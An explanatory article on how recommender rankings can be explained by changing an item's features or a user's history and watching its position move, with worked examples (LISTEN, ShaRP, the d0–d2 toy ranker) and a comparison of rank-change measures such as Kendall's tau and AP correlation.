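# Explaining a recommender's ranking by changing an item's features and watching its position

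## How a recommender orders items and what it means to explain a position

A recommender system is software that picks a few items from a large stock to show a particular person, usually as a ranked list. News apps, shops, video services and social networks all use one.

One way to explain why an item stands where it does in such a list is to change one of the facts about it that the system uses, run the system again, and see whether the item moves. If it moves a long way, that fact mattered to its position. In *Faithfully Explaining Rankings in a News Recommender System*, ter Hoeve, Schuth and colleagues (2018) built an explainer on this idea, called LISTEN, for the news service Blendle. In *ShaRP*, Pliatsika, Fonseca and colleagues (2024) approached the same question with the Shapley value, a tool from game theory that averages a fact's effect over many combinations of the others.

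### From a request to a list

A recommender may have billions of items to choose from, too many for a complex model to score each time someone opens an app, so it works in stages. *E2E-GRec* (2025) describes the three typical stages. Candidate generation retrieves a small subset that might suit the user, ranking scores that subset with a more sophisticated model, and re-ranking adjusts the result for diversity, fairness or revenue.

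The code that X (2026) published for its For You feed shows how the system handles a request. The system first fetches the user's recent likes, replies and shares, and the list of accounts the user follows. It then gathers recent posts by those accounts and uses a similarity search to find posts by other accounts. Filters remove duplicates, old posts, posts by blocked authors and posts the user has already seen. The remaining posts form the candidate set, which is all the items that the system ranks together for one user at one time.

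For every candidate, a neural network predicts the probability of fifteen actions, from liking the post to reporting it. The system multiplies each probability by a weight, which is negative for actions such as blocking or reporting, and adds up the products:

score = Σ weight × P(action)

The system then lowers the scores of posts by authors who appear repeatedly and adjusts the scores of posts from accounts the user does not follow. It then sorts the candidates by final score and keeps the first k, called the top-k. An item's position, or rank, is its place in the sorted list, with 1 at the top.

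A ranking model's features are its named inputs. Blendle's ranker had nine when ter Hoeve and colleagues studied it, all readable by a person. They include the article's rating, its number of images, whether the user follows its topic, whether the user follows its newspaper, and any negative feedback the user has given on either. Most of these depend on both the reader and the article, so the same article has different feature values for different readers. Blendle scored many articles and showed each reader the top 25. X's rankings are harder to explain through named features because the company reports that it has removed every hand-engineered feature and lets the network learn from engagement histories.

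### Why a position is relative

Each item has its own score, but its position also depends on the other items' scores. Pliatsika and colleagues show the difference between score and position with eight imaginary college applicants, ranked by the score 0.4 × GPA + 0.4 × SAT + 0.2 × essay.

| Applicant | GPA | SAT | Essay | Score | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bob | 4 | 5 | 5 | 4.6 | 1 |
| Cal | 4 | 5 | 5 | 4.6 | 2 |
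| Dia | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4.4 | 3 |
| Eli | 4 | 5 | 3 | 4.2 | 4 |
| Fay | 5 | 4 | 3 | 4.2 | 5 |
| Kat | 5 | 4 | 2 | 4.0 | 6 |
| Leo | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3.8 | 7 |
| Osi | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3.0 | 8 |

If Dia's essay mark rises from 4 to 5, her score goes up to 4.6, but she stays third because she is now tied with Bob and Cal, and the table lists tied applicants alphabetically. If instead Dia's mark stays at 4 and Eli's essay mark rises from 3 to 5, Eli's score becomes 4.6 and Dia drops to fourth, although nothing about her has changed.

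The weights in the formula are a poor guide to how much each feature affects the order, because the effect also depends on how much the candidates differ on that feature. A feature with a large weight has little effect if all the candidates have nearly the same value for it, and one with a small weight can determine the order if their values differ widely. Pliatsika and colleagues also rank the eight applicants by essay alone, the feature with the smallest weight, and get the same top four in the same order. That match depends on how ties are broken, since Eli, Fay, Leo and Osi all have a 3 for their essays.

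So a complete and correct account of Dia's score would still leave her position unexplained.

### What kind of explanation this is

Changing an item's features and watching its position is one of a family of methods for explaining models. *Explainable Information Retrieval* (Anand, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) sets out much of the vocabulary for these methods, as applied to search engines. A post-hoc explanation covers a model that has already been trained, rather than one designed to be simple enough to read directly. A model-agnostic method treats the model as a black box, meaning it needs no access to the model's internals. The paper further divides model-agnostic methods by whether the explainer gets both the scores and the ranking or only the ranking. An explainer that only watches positions can work with the ranking alone, as long as it can feed in altered inputs.

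The result is a feature attribution, which gives each feature a number for its contribution to an outcome, such as the item's score or its position. The choice of outcome matters a good deal. *The Importance of Parameters in Ranking Functions* (Standke and colleagues, 2026) also distinguishes value-based from function-based explanations. A value-based explanation attributes Dia's place to her marks, such as the 4 for her essay, while a function-based one attributes it to parts of the formula, such as the weight of 0.2 on essays. LISTEN and ShaRP are value-based.

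Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation covers a single case, which in search means one query and in a recommender means one user's list. A global explanation covers the model's behaviour in general. *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods* (2022) gives the global example of a text-matching formula that tends to favour short documents under one of its settings but not under another. Ter Hoeve and colleagues define the terms differently. They call an explanation global if it covers the entire model and local if it covers only a part, and they say they aim for global ones. By the more common definition, their explanations are local because they give reasons for one article's place in one reader's list.

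### Descriptions, justifications and faithfulness

Before LISTEN, Blendle already gave readers reasons for its recommendations, such as "Because you seem to like a long read every now and then." The system produced these reasons by comparing properties of the article with properties of the reader, so someone who often reads long articles could see this one next to a long article. Article length is not among the nine features of Blendle's ranker, so it could have affected the ranking only indirectly, if at all, even though the reason may well be true of the reader.

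Ter Hoeve and colleagues describe the problem using the distinction that Jesse Vig, Shilad Sen and John Riedl drew in 2009 between description and justification. A description shows how the algorithm reached its result, while a justification gives the user a sensible reason for the recommendation, which may be unrelated to the algorithm. In *J-Recs*, Park, Kan and colleagues (2020) define justifying a recommendation as explaining why a user might like the item, and their method can add such reasons to the output of any recommender.

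A recommender can honestly show text that helps people choose without describing why it recommended an item, as long as nobody mistakes the text for such a description. Someone choosing a film may be better served by a fair summary of its reviews than by an account of a neural network. *Measuring the Impact of Explanation Bias* (Balog, Radlinski and Petrov, 2023) reports an experiment with explanations that were explicitly not meant to describe the system's reasons. Its 129 participants repeatedly chose one of three films they had not seen. In the neutral condition, each film came with two good points and two bad ones from reviews. In the biased conditions, one film, picked at random, got a more favourable or less favourable mix, up to four good points and no bad ones. The bias significantly changed what people chose, more strongly when the points were listed than when they were written as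 flowing prose. An explanation's effect on people's choices is therefore not evidence that it is accurate.

The missing quality is called faithfulness, or fidelity. Ter Hoeve and colleagues call an explainer faithful if its explanations are based solely on the underlying structure of the algorithm. In *Fidelity-Aware Recommendation Explanations via Stochastic Path Integration*, Barkan, Schein and colleagues (2025) define fidelity as how accurately an explanation reflects the recommender's actual decision process, and criticize research on recommenders for mostly looking at persuasion, clarity and satisfaction instead. Language models have made a lack of fidelity easier to overlook, because their explanations can be fluent but empty. *FIRE* (2025) collects examples such as "it was a good movie", which would fit any film and any ranking.

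Faithfulness can be tested, at least in part. Barkan and colleagues illustrate one test with a user to whom a model recommends *The Lion King*. They delete from the user's history the items that the explanation credits and run the model again. If the film falls sharply down the list, those items were keeping it high. If it doesn't move, the explanation was wrong, even if it sounded plausible.

The most faithful explanation of an algorithm is the algorithm itself, as ter Hoeve and colleagues concede, but often even experts cannot read it, so any usable explanation leaves something out. Two faithful methods can also disagree about which features are important to the same list, because "important" has several meanings. In *RankingSHAP*, Heuss, de Rijke and Anand (2024) blame much of the confusion over conflicting attributions on researchers not saying which meaning they intended.

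### One item, two items or the whole list

An explanation of a ranking can be pointwise, pairwise or listwise. A pointwise explanation accounts for one item's score. For example, the applicant Dia scores 4.4 because her GPA contributes 2.0, her SAT 1.6 and her essay 0.8. In this explanation, GPA is her most important feature. A pairwise explanation accounts for the order of two items. Dia beats Eli by 0.4 on GPA and loses to him by 0.4 on SAT, so those two features cancel and her essay puts her ahead. A listwise explanation accounts for the order of the whole list.

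Researchers use "listwise explanation" in two ways. Anand and colleagues mean an explanation that aims to cover every decision in the ranking at once. Ter Hoeve and colleagues mean any explanation that takes the entire ranking into account, including one that concerns a single item's position. The second meaning is the useful one for asking why Dia is third.

The terms pointwise, pairwise and listwise also name ways of training a ranker, which causes confusion. In pointwise training, the model learns to predict a score for each item (*Valid Explanations for Learning to Rank Models*, 2020). In pairwise training, it learns which of two items should come first. In listwise training, it learns to optimise a measure of the quality of the whole order. The type of training doesn't restrict the choice of explanation method, since a black-box method works the same way however the ranker was trained.

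It is reasonable to consider the whole list when explaining an item's position, because sorting makes positions interdependent even when scores are not. X's network is an example. Its designers blocked the candidates from influencing one another's predictions, so a post gets the same prediction whatever the other candidates are, but its position still depends on how they score. Ter Hoeve and colleagues also favor listwise explanations, but for a weaker reason. They say that many of the best rankers learn from entire lists, and that only a listwise explanation can be faithful to such a ranker. However, Heuss and colleagues note that a model with listwise training usually still scores each document from that document's features alone, and the system then sorts by score. Such a model is a pointwise scorer, meaning that its score for an item does not depend on the other candidates.

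Some systems also let an item's neighbours in the list affect its score. X does this in a small way by penalising repeated authors. The re-ranking models that *GReF* (2025) reviews typically take the entire list as input and model the relations between items, so changing one item's features can also change the other items' scores.

### Who wants to know

A reader who knows the true reason an article is at the top can act on it, for example by unfollowing a topic. The company may have other purposes for giving an explanation. *Designing Explanations for Group Recommender Systems* (2021) lists persuading the user to buy, teaching the user about the items and raising trust in the system. A justification can serve all of these purposes without being faithful to how the system ranked the article.

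Developers need descriptions because they use them to change the model or choose between models. Heuss and colleagues imagine two rankers for job candidates with similar performance and the same inputs. One uses the candidate's university to put grades from different institutions on a common scale. The other has learned to penalise graduates of one university and favour graduates of another. A list of the most important features would probably look the same for both, with the university and the minimum job requirements at the top. The developer has to know how much each feature counts to see that the biased ranker gives more weight to the university than to meeting the requirements.

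An item's supplier, or a person being ranked, may want to know what to change to move up. Pliatsika and colleagues call this recourse. In their example, one more point on the essay would not move Dia up, but one more point on the SAT would raise her score to 4.8 and put her first. Suppliers cannot change every feature. For example, a newspaper on Blendle could add images to an article but could not make a reader follow its topic.

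An auditor asks whether the ranking is correct and lawful, and will usually want evidence from many lists instead of one. Ter Hoeve and colleagues cite the European Union's data protection regulation, the GDPR, as a reason companies must be able to explain algorithmic decisions. A justification does not help here, because it can stay the same even when the ranker changes completely. Unlike the company's developers, an outside auditor needs the operator's cooperation to rerun the ranker on altered inputs.

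## The central idea: a feature matters if changing it moves the item

In LISTEN, ter Hoeve and colleagues count a feature as important to an item's position if changing the feature's value substantially changes the ranking, and as unimportant otherwise. Importance in this sense depends on what the ranker would have done with a different input.

To turn the rule into a number, let r be the item's current position. Replace the value of feature j with another value v, leave the item's other features and all the other candidates alone, rank again, and write r(j→v) for the new position. Then repeat this for every value in a chosen set V. The substituted values are the reference values, and the importance of feature j is the average distance that the item moved:

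importance(j) = (1/|V|) × Σ |r(j→v) − r|, summed over all v in V

An importance of 0 means that no substitution moved the item, and an importance of 2 means that it moved two places on average. *Local Stability of Rankings* (Campbell, 2026) defines the same absolute difference between an item's old and new positions and treats the ranking function as a black box.

The formula leaves open what to change, what value to change it to, and how to measure the movement. LISTEN changes one feature of one item at a time, while ShaRP changes several features of an item together. Heuss and colleagues mask the same features in every document on the list. The choice of value matters because setting a feature to zero may move the item even if setting it to the average does not. The formula measures a fall from 1st to 2nd as equal to a fall from 80th to 81st, and it doesn't distinguish rises from falls.

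Similar choices arise beyond ranking. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, showed that 26 explanation methods all work by simulating the removal of features. The methods differ in how they remove a feature, which model behaviour they examine, and how they summarise each feature's influence. Unlike most removal-based methods, LISTEN and ShaRP examine the order of the items instead of a prediction.

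### A worked example with three items

Ter Hoeve and colleagues introduce their method with a ranker that has three features and this scoring function:

score = 0.2x0 + 0.3x1 + 0.5x2

The features x0 and x1 can take any value from 0 to 1, and x2 any value from 0.6 to 1. The three items are d0 = (1, 1, 1), d1 = (0.5, 0.5, 1) and d2 = (1, 0, 0.7). The table gives the range of scores each item can reach when one feature varies and the other two stay fixed.

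| Item | Score | Position | Varying x0 | Varying x1 | Varying x2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| d0 | 1.00 | 1 | 0.80–1.00, stays 1st | 0.70–1.00, can fall to 2nd | 0.80–1.00, stays 1st |
| d1 | 0.75 | 2 | 0.65–0.85, stays 2nd | 0.60–0.90, stays 2nd | 0.55–0.75, can tie with d2 |
| d2 | 0.55 | 3 | 0.35–0.55, stays 3rd | 0.55–0.85, can rise to 2nd | 0.50–0.70, stays 3rd |

Item d0 leads d1 by 0.25, and x1 is the only feature that can lower d0's score by more than that. Once x1 falls below 1/6, d0 drops to second. Lowering x0 to zero reduces the score by only 0.2, as does lowering x2 to 0.6, its minimum. So lowering x2 alone can't change d0's position, even though x2 supplies half of d0's score and would be judged its most important feature from the score alone.

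The score of item d2 must rise by more than 0.2 to pass d1's. Its x0 is already at the maximum, and raising x2 to 1 adds only 0.15. Raising x1 adds up to 0.3, so d2 moves into second place once x1 exceeds 2/3. Ter Hoeve and colleagues give d2's score with x2 at its minimum as 0.45. The correct figure is 0.5, but d2 ranks last with either score.

If the reference values for x1 run from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01, excluding the actual value, then 17 of the 100 substitutions move d0 and 34 move d2, each time by one place. So x1 has an importance of 0.17 for d0 and 0.34 for d2, and the other features of both items have an importance of 0.

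Ter Hoeve and colleagues ran the same test in steps of 0.01, but measured movement with a rank correlation coefficient. It equals 1 when the ranking stays the same and drops further for changes near the top. For both d0 and d2, x1 gets 0.83 and the other features get 1.0. In the counts above, d2 moves twice as often as d0, but its moves are lower in the list and each one lowers the coefficient half as much, so the two values for x1 are the same.

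Their results for d1 are harder to accept: 0.64 for x0, 0.67 for x1 and 0.99 for x2. Counting the single tie with d2 as a swap would give the 0.99. But the figures for x0 and x1 should both be 1.0, because on the numbers they state, neither feature can change d1's place. In a later test on the same three items, ter Hoeve and colleagues trace most of LISTEN's errors to d1 and explain that x0 and x1 have similar effects on it. On the stated numbers neither has any effect, so there is no right answer for LISTEN to produce.

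The example also shows that a feature's effect can depend on whether it is changed in one item or in all of them. Changing x1 in d0 alone can move d0 out of first place. But if x1 took the same value in all three items, the order would stay the same whatever that value was, because the other two features contribute 0.7 to d0, 0.6 to d1 and 0.55 to d2. Giving all the items the same x0 or the same x2 would not change the order either, so masking any single feature across the whole list would show no effect.

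### Why movement should count as importance

The argument for the method has three premises:

- A feature is important to an outcome if the outcome depends on it counterfactually, meaning that the outcome would have been different if the feature had been different.
- The outcome to explain is the item's position.
- Whoever is explaining the ranking can run the model on any input they like.

If all three are true, changing features and recording positions measures importance directly. Each of them needs some qualification.

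#### Importance as counterfactual dependence

The idea that causes are things that make a difference has a long history. Covert and colleagues connect feature removal to the method of difference, one of John Stuart Mill's five methods for inferring causes, and to what psychologists call subtractive counterfactuals, in which people judge an event's influence by imagining the situation without it. They also stress that such tests show what causes the model's output, not what causes things in the world. For example, changing Blendle's input "topic followed by user" shows how the ranker uses that input, but not what would happen if the reader actually followed the topic. The reader might then buy more articles about it, which would raise the value of another feature the ranker uses.

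The item d1 is a problem for this premise. Its position depends on its features, since lowering x0 to 0 and x2 to 0.6 together cuts its score to 0.45 and puts it last. But no change to a single feature moves it past a rival. Lowering x2 to 0.6 comes closest, tying d1 with d2 and leaving their order to the tie-breaking rule. One-at-a-time perturbation misses the dependence because the other features hold d1 in place when only one changes. Counterfactual accounts of causation have similar trouble with two gunmen who fire at the same moment, because the victim would still have died if only one of them had fired.

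Ter Hoeve and colleagues' rule is much more reliable when changing a feature moves the item, because this shows that the position depends on that feature. If changing the feature alone doesn't move the item, the feature may still matter in combination with others, which is why some methods change several features together.

#### Position as the thing to explain

The best argument for explaining an item's position is that the feature contributing most to its score can be the wrong explanation for its rank. Tan, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Explainable Recommendation*, give an example with phones. A recommender multiplies how much the user cares about each aspect of a phone by how well the phone does on it, and adds up the results. Phone A comes first with 42 points, of which 18 come from its screen, 15 from its battery and 9 from its price. An explanation based on the largest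 contribution would cite the screen, but Phone A has the worst screen of all the phones, so the screen can't be why it beat them. Lowering its battery rating from 3 to 2.1, however, reduces its total to 37.5, and it is no longer recommended.

The most important feature of d2 is x1, even though x1 is 0 and adds nothing to the item's score. This explains why d2 is last, since a high x1 would have lifted it to second, but it would be a poor answer to why the system recommended d2, because "because of x1" suggests that x1 counted in its favour. An explainer therefore has to record whether a feature's value helps or hurts the item's position, which the average of absolute movements does not show.

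Positions also don't show how far apart the items are. Campbell compares a race won by 0.2 seconds with one won by 20 seconds. In Campbell's main example, a fictitious Lakefront University leads a ranking of computer science departments based on publication counts. It would fall to third with four fewer publications in systems research, but it would take 17 fewer to put it fourth. The top three departments are nearly equal and the fourth is far behind, so we learn little about Lakefront's quality from a drop to third, but a lot from a further drop to fourth.

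A position-based importance also depends on which other items are in the candidate set. If d1 dropped out, changing any single feature would not move d0, because d0's score would never go below 0.7 and d2 has only 0.55. The importance of x1 to d0 would fall to zero, although d0 and the model had not changed. That is correct as an explanation of why d0 is first in this list, but the importance is not a lasting property of the article.

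#### Asking the model anything

A company can usually rerun its own ranker on altered inputs, but a model also scores combinations of values that never occur. Hooker and Mentch (2019) point out in *Please Stop Permuting Features* that shuffling pregnancy status in a dataset that also records gender means evaluating the model on pregnant men as often as on pregnant women.

They show the consequences with a simulation in which the outcome depends on only one feature, and a second, irrelevant feature is strongly correlated with the first. They trained a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, on 200 such cases. Within the range of the data, the forest's predictions depended little on the irrelevant feature. Shuffling creates combinations far from any training case, where the predictions do depend on that feature, so it appears important.

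In a narrow sense, that result is faithful to the model, because the forest does respond to the second feature in those regions. But it describes behaviour that no real case would trigger. The danger is smaller at Blendle than in most places, because the company had checked that its ranker's features were uncorrelated. The usual remedy is to allow only plausible substitutions, and *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (2026) proposes new ways to do this. However, restricting the shuffling can make correlated features look much less important than they are, according to *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025).

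Whether an impossible change is a problem also depends on the purpose of the explanation. *Leaf Values as Coordinates* (2026) gives an example in which a method advises a credit applicant to raise the average age of their accounts from 38 months to 74, which would require having opened them three years earlier. This is useless as advice, but it may still correctly show a developer that the model gives weight to account age.

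### How the method differs from permutation importance

The statistician Leo Breiman introduced permutation importance in 2001. It shuffles one feature's values across a whole dataset and measures how much worse the model's predictions become. As Hooker and Mentch write it, with L for the loss, meaning the size of the error on one case:

importance(j) = Σ [L(with feature j shuffled) − L(with the actual values)], summed over all cases

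Measuring how much a feature contributes to accuracy over the whole dataset requires knowing the right answers. Explaining an item's position requires only the model, and works equally well for a bad ranking. The two can easily give different results. For example, a feature that few articles have may move one article ten places in one reader's list but hardly affect average accuracy.

A closer relative is the individual conditional expectation plot, which traces the prediction for a single case as one feature varies. Plotting position instead shows the information that the importance formula averages. For d2, the score rises linearly from 0.55 to 0.85 as x1 goes from 0 to 1, but the position stays at 3 until x1 passes 2/3 and then jumps to 2. Typically, most changes in an item's score leave its position unchanged, while a few shift it abruptly.

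### How it differs from finding the smallest change

Another family of methods looks for the smallest change that would produce a different outcome. Tan and colleagues search for the smallest worsening of an item's aspects that removes it from the top-k. They measure size by combining the squared changes with a penalty for each aspect changed, to keep the explanation short. A typical explanation is "If the phone had been slightly worse on battery, it would not have been recommended."

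Campbell uses small changes to judge how well an item deserves its place. The user specifies which changes are reasonable and how many places count as a significant move. An item's local stability is the share of reasonable changes that fall within a zone where the item is sure not to move that far. Computing this exactly is intractable, so Campbell estimates it by sampling. In a learned ranking of basketball players, the estimate suggested that Joel Embiid's high place was poorly founded because the ranking function had overfitted to him. Most of the top ten departments in CSRankings, a ranking of computer science departments, were fairly stable.

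Small changes and average movements can single out different features. The smallest joint change that brings d0 level with d1, measured by the sum of squares, lowers x0 by 0.13, x1 by 0.20 and x2 by 0.33. x2 changes the most, even though it has no importance when features change one at a time. Both results are correct, because the smallest change shows how d0 could most easily lose its lead, while the average shows how far each feature can move d0 when it alone varies across its whole range.

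Covert and colleagues prefer summaries of many removals, because we learn little from one small change about the features it leaves alone, and covering them all would take many such changes. They accept that a single counterfactual is easier to understand. The smallest change may be better for a reader who wants one reason, but a summary is more useful for a developer who wants to compare all the features.

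### Removing items from the user's history

When a recommender has few or no named features, researchers usually explain its rankings by deleting items from the user's history, much as Barkan and colleagues did in their *Lion King* test. The logic is the same as for changing an item's features. With a pointwise scorer, however, changing an article's features alters only that article's score, while deleting something from the user's history can alter every candidate's score.

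Nguyen, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *From Top-1 to Top-K*, compared eleven explainers of this kind, which earlier researchers had tested on different data with different measures. They used six recommenders, three datasets covering fashion, films and music, and 500 randomly chosen users. Some explainers score the importance of each past interaction, and others directly pick a set of interactions to change. For the second kind, the main measure was how often the change pushed a recommended item out of the top three or top five. The table shows results for the top three on the film dataset, MovieLens 1M, where users average 95 films in their history. Matrix factorization represents each user and film by a short list of learned numbers, and LightGCN works on the whole network of users and films.

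| Explainer | Recommender | Item left the top three | Average number of changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACCENT | Matrix factorization | 18% | 1.0 |
| PRINCE | Matrix factorization | 14% | 10.3 |
| LXR | Matrix factorization | 81% | 11.2 |
| UNR-Explainer | LightGCN | 19% | 1.2 |
| CF-GNNExplainer | LightGCN | 37% | 4.6 |
| C2Explainer | LightGCN | 98% | 222,185 |

An explainer's success rate means little unless we also know how many changes it made. Explainers that succeeded more often usually needed more changes, though PRINCE made ten times as many as ACCENT and still did worse. C2Explainer, which can also change other users' interactions, almost always moved the item, but its average number of changes was more than a third of the number of interactions in the dataset, which is too many for anyone to use as an explanation.

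No explainer was best everywhere. LXR, a neural network trained to predict which interactions matter, did best at scoring interactions for matrix factorization. But on the fashion data, LIME-RS, which fits a simple linear model around each case, beat it by a wide margin for a recommender called DiffRec. For the recommenders that work from a single user's history, items at the top of the list were harder to remove than items lower down. Nguyen and colleagues had expected this because score gaps are smaller further down, but part of the difference comes from the measure, since the first item has to fall five places to leave the top five and the fifth item only one.

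In *Why This, Not That?*, Varasteh, Bogina and colleagues (2026) studied why a recommender ranks one item above another. For each user, they took the top recommendation and a random item from places 2 to 10. They deleted items from the user's history, 10% at a time and most important first, until the two recommendations swapped places. In one example, *Alien* ranked above *Braveheart* for a user whose history included *Halloween*, *Forbidden Planet* and *Brazil*. Deleting those three films reversed the order.

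They tested eight explainers with two recommenders on films, music and Pinterest data. The best overall was a version of LXR that they had trained to compare pairs of items. On the film data with matrix factorization, it found a reversal for 80% of users and deleted 24 films on average, about a quarter of a typical history. Deleting the most popular films first worked for 56% of users and took 50 films. On the music data, the LXR version needed only 7 deletions on average and succeeded for 81% of users. It came second to ACCENT in one of the six comparisons. These averages leave out the users for whom an explainer found no reversal, so they understate how hard the order is to change.

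Some reversals may be impossible. Varasteh and colleagues doubt that any realistic change to one person's history would make a mainstream recommender rank Abbas Kiarostami's *A Taste of Cherry* above *Barbie*. If they are right, no available change could explain the film's position, just as none could explain d1's.

The two studies also suggest that changing one feature at a time works better for a ranker like Blendle's, which has nine features, than for a system that combines dozens of small signals. If it takes 24 deletions to swap two films in the ranking, deleting a single film usually won't change their order, so every deleted film will seem unimportant.

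Long lists of deletions are also hard to present to users. Varasteh and colleagues suggest summarising them, for instance as "25 Marvel action films". Many of the deleted items were very popular, and a user may find it hard to imagine never having seen *Star Wars* or *Titanic*. When the researchers trained the explainer on histories without the most popular 15% of items, the share of users whose order it could reverse under matrix factorization fell to 56% for films and 24% for music. They have not yet tested whether users find any of these explanations helpful.

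## Measuring how far the ranking moved

Averaging the number of places an item moves is one way to turn a changed ranking into a number. Standke and colleagues call any rule that does this an effect function. The choice of function matters because it can change which of two changes counts as bigger. Heuss and colleagues say that no measure suits every purpose, because a ranking contains many decisions and people may want any of them explained.

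### Local, top-k and global effects

Standke and colleagues sort effect functions into three groups. Local functions measure the change for one item, top-k functions compare which items make up the top k, and global functions compare the whole order. The researchers change the weights in the scoring formula rather than the items' feature values, but the same functions work for feature changes because their only inputs are the old and new rankings.

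In their example, a ranker scores four items by adding up two columns of numbers, and the items rank 1, 2, 3, 4 when the columns have equal weight. Doubling the weight of column 2 moves item 4 from last place to first and the others down by one. Doubling the weight of column 1 instead swaps items 1 and 3. The table compares the two changes, with k = 2 and the local functions applied to item 4.

| Group | Effect function | Question it answers | Item 4 jumps to the top | Items 1 and 3 swap |
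|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local | Signed change of position | What is the item's new position minus its old one? | −3 | 0 |
| Local | Top-k membership | Did the item enter (+1) or leave (−1) the top k? | +1 | 0 |
| Top-k | Top-k difference | How many items are in only one of the two top-k sets? | 2 | 2 |
| Top-k | Any change | Did the top-k set change at all? | 1 | 1 |
| Global | Kendall's tau distance | How many pairs of items changed order? | 3 | 3 |
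| Global | Maximum displacement | How far did the item that moved furthest go? | 3 | 2 |
| Global | Hamming distance | How many items changed position? | 4 | 2 |

A negative change of position means that the item rose. Two changes to a ranking can be equally large by Kendall's tau even though item 4 gains three places in one and none in the other. Someone asking why item 4 is last therefore needs a local function, which measures how far that one item moved. A global function, such as Kendall's tau, measures change across the whole ranking and suits a developer who wants to know how much a weight affects the ranking in general.

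Researchers usually report Kendall's tau as a coefficient instead of a count. With C for the number of pairs in the same order in both rankings, D for the number in opposite order and N for the number of items, it is

τ = (C − D) / (N(N − 1)/2)

which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones.

### When only one item moves

With a pointwise scorer, changing one item's features leaves the other items in the same order. Suppose the item moves from position p to position q. A pair can change order only if it includes the moved item, and the pairs that do change are the ones it forms with the items it passes. There are |q − p| of those, so D is simply the number of places moved:

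τ = 1 − 4|q − p| / (N(N − 1))

Maximum displacement is also |q − p|, since each item that the moved one passes shifts by one place. Hamming distance is |q − p| + 1. When only one item moves, these three global measures give no more information than the item's change in position, and they omit its direction. A list-wide measure can add only a weighting by where in the list the move happened.

The coefficient also understates large moves by a single item. If an item falls from first to last in a list of 100 and the others keep their order, τ is still 0.96. *A New Rank Correlation Coefficient for Information Retrieval* (Yilmaz, Aslam and Robertson, 2008) reports that researchers often treat two rankings as effectively equivalent if τ is 0.9 or more. By that rule of thumb, moving one item in this list would never count as changing the ranking, whichever of its features was changed.

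Global measures are more useful when many items move at once, as when Heuss and colleagues mask a feature in every document. But changes near the bottom of the list can then outweigh changes near the top. Vigna (2014), in *A Weighted Correlation Index for Rankings with Ties*, ranked about four million Wikipedia pages by their number of incoming links and by PageRank, which gives more credit for links from important pages. The top 20 pages in each ranking have 18 in common, yet τ for the whole list is only 0.75. Among pages with one or two incoming links, τ drops to 0.31, so much of the disagreement is about pages that hardly anyone would look for. Heuss and colleagues suggest, as one remedy, counting only pairs that include a document in the top k.

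### Giving more weight to the top

Ter Hoeve and colleagues chose a different remedy for LISTEN, the AP rank correlation, because Blendle's readers see only the top of the list. Yilmaz and colleagues had introduced this coefficient for comparing rankings in which mistakes near the top matter most:

τ_AP = 2/(N − 1) × Σ C(i)/(i − 1) − 1, summed over i from 2 to N

Here C(i) is the number of items above position i in the new ranking that were also above the item at position i in the original ranking. Each item below the top therefore contributes the share of the items above it that were also above it originally. A misplaced item near the top lowers the score more because the items just below it have few others above them.

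The list of d0, d1 and d2 shows the effect:

| New order | C(2)/1 | C(3)/2 | τ_AP | Kendall's τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| d1, d0, d2 (top two swapped) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1/3 |
| d0, d2, d1 (bottom two swapped) | 1 | 1/2 | 0.5 | 1/3 |

Yilmaz and colleagues give a longer example with eight search engines. In one ranking, only the best four are out of order, and in another, only the worst four are, in a similar way. Kendall's τ with the true order is 0.64 for both, but the AP formula gives 0.24 when the errors are at the top and 0.77 when they are at the bottom. If errors are spread evenly through the list, the two coefficients are equal on average.

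For a single moving item, the AP formula simplifies. A fall from p to q gives

τ_AP = 1 − 2/(N − 1) × (q − p)/(q − 1)

and a rise from p to q gives

τ_AP = 1 − 2/(N − 1) × (1/q + 1/(q + 1) + … + 1/(p − 1))

The next table applies these formulas to a list of 100 items of which the user sees 25.

| Move | Signed change | Top-25 membership | Kendall's τ | τ_AP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st to 2nd | +1 | 0 | 0.9996 | 0.980 |
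| 1st to 11th | +10 | 0 | 0.996 | 0.980 |
| 1st to 100th | +99 | −1 | 0.960 | 0.980 |
| 11th to 1st | −10 | 0 | 0.996 | 0.941 |
| 20th to 30th | +10 | −1 | 0.996 | 0.993 |
| 80th to 90th | +10 | 0 | 0.996 | 0.998 |

The AP correlation does what ter Hoeve and colleagues wanted in one respect, since a move of ten places near the top counts for more than the same move near the bottom. But a fall from first place gets the same value however far the item falls, because only the fallen item has items wrongly ranked above it, and all the items above it are wrong whether there is one or 99. A rise from 11th to 1st lowers the coefficient about three times as much as a fall from 1st to 11th.

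Both oddities arise because the coefficient is not symmetric. It measures how well one ranking matches another that is taken as the truth. Swapping the two rankings doesn't solve the problem, because every rise to first place would then get the same value. Yilmaz and colleagues suggest averaging the two versions when neither ranking is the true one, and the average distinguishes short falls from long ones. In LISTEN's pseudocode, ter Hoeve and colleagues compute the coefficient for the new ranking, which suggests they take the original as the truth. If so, LISTEN cannot distinguish a change that drops the top article to second from one that drops it off the reader's list.

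The values also depend on list length. Swapping the top two items gives 0 in a list of three and 0.98 in a list of 100, so it makes little sense to compare coefficients between users whose candidate sets differ in size.

The signed change and top-k membership together are easier to interpret than any of the coefficients when explaining one item's position. A supplier can understand "this feature moves the article down ten places and out of the top 25", but would struggle to interpret a coefficient of 0.993.

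### Direction and ties

Like the average of absolute movements, the global measures don't show whether the item gained or lost. LISTEN shows the direction by averaging separately over substitutions that raise the item's score and ones that lower it. Averaging all the signed changes together can cancel out a feature's effect. If one substitution lifts an item five places and another drops it five, the average is zero, even though the feature affects the item's position.

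Ties cause a different problem, because an item with the same score as others has no definite position until some rule breaks the tie. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) show how much the rule can matter in *Tie Handling Is Part of the Evaluation Protocol*. They took 30,000 test lists of Amazon beauty products, each with one product that the user later reviewed and 30 random others, and scored the products with a crude formula that produced many ties. The software stored the reviewed product first and kept tied products in stored order, and a standard measure of ranking quality came out at 0.85. When they broke ties without using the stored order, the measure fell to 0.17, although every product's score was the same.

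An explainer could make the same mistake. Suppose it removes an item from the list, changes a feature and adds the altered copy at the end. A sort that keeps tied items in their stored order will then place the altered item after any others with the same score. The item may appear to drop several places for reasons unrelated to the feature.

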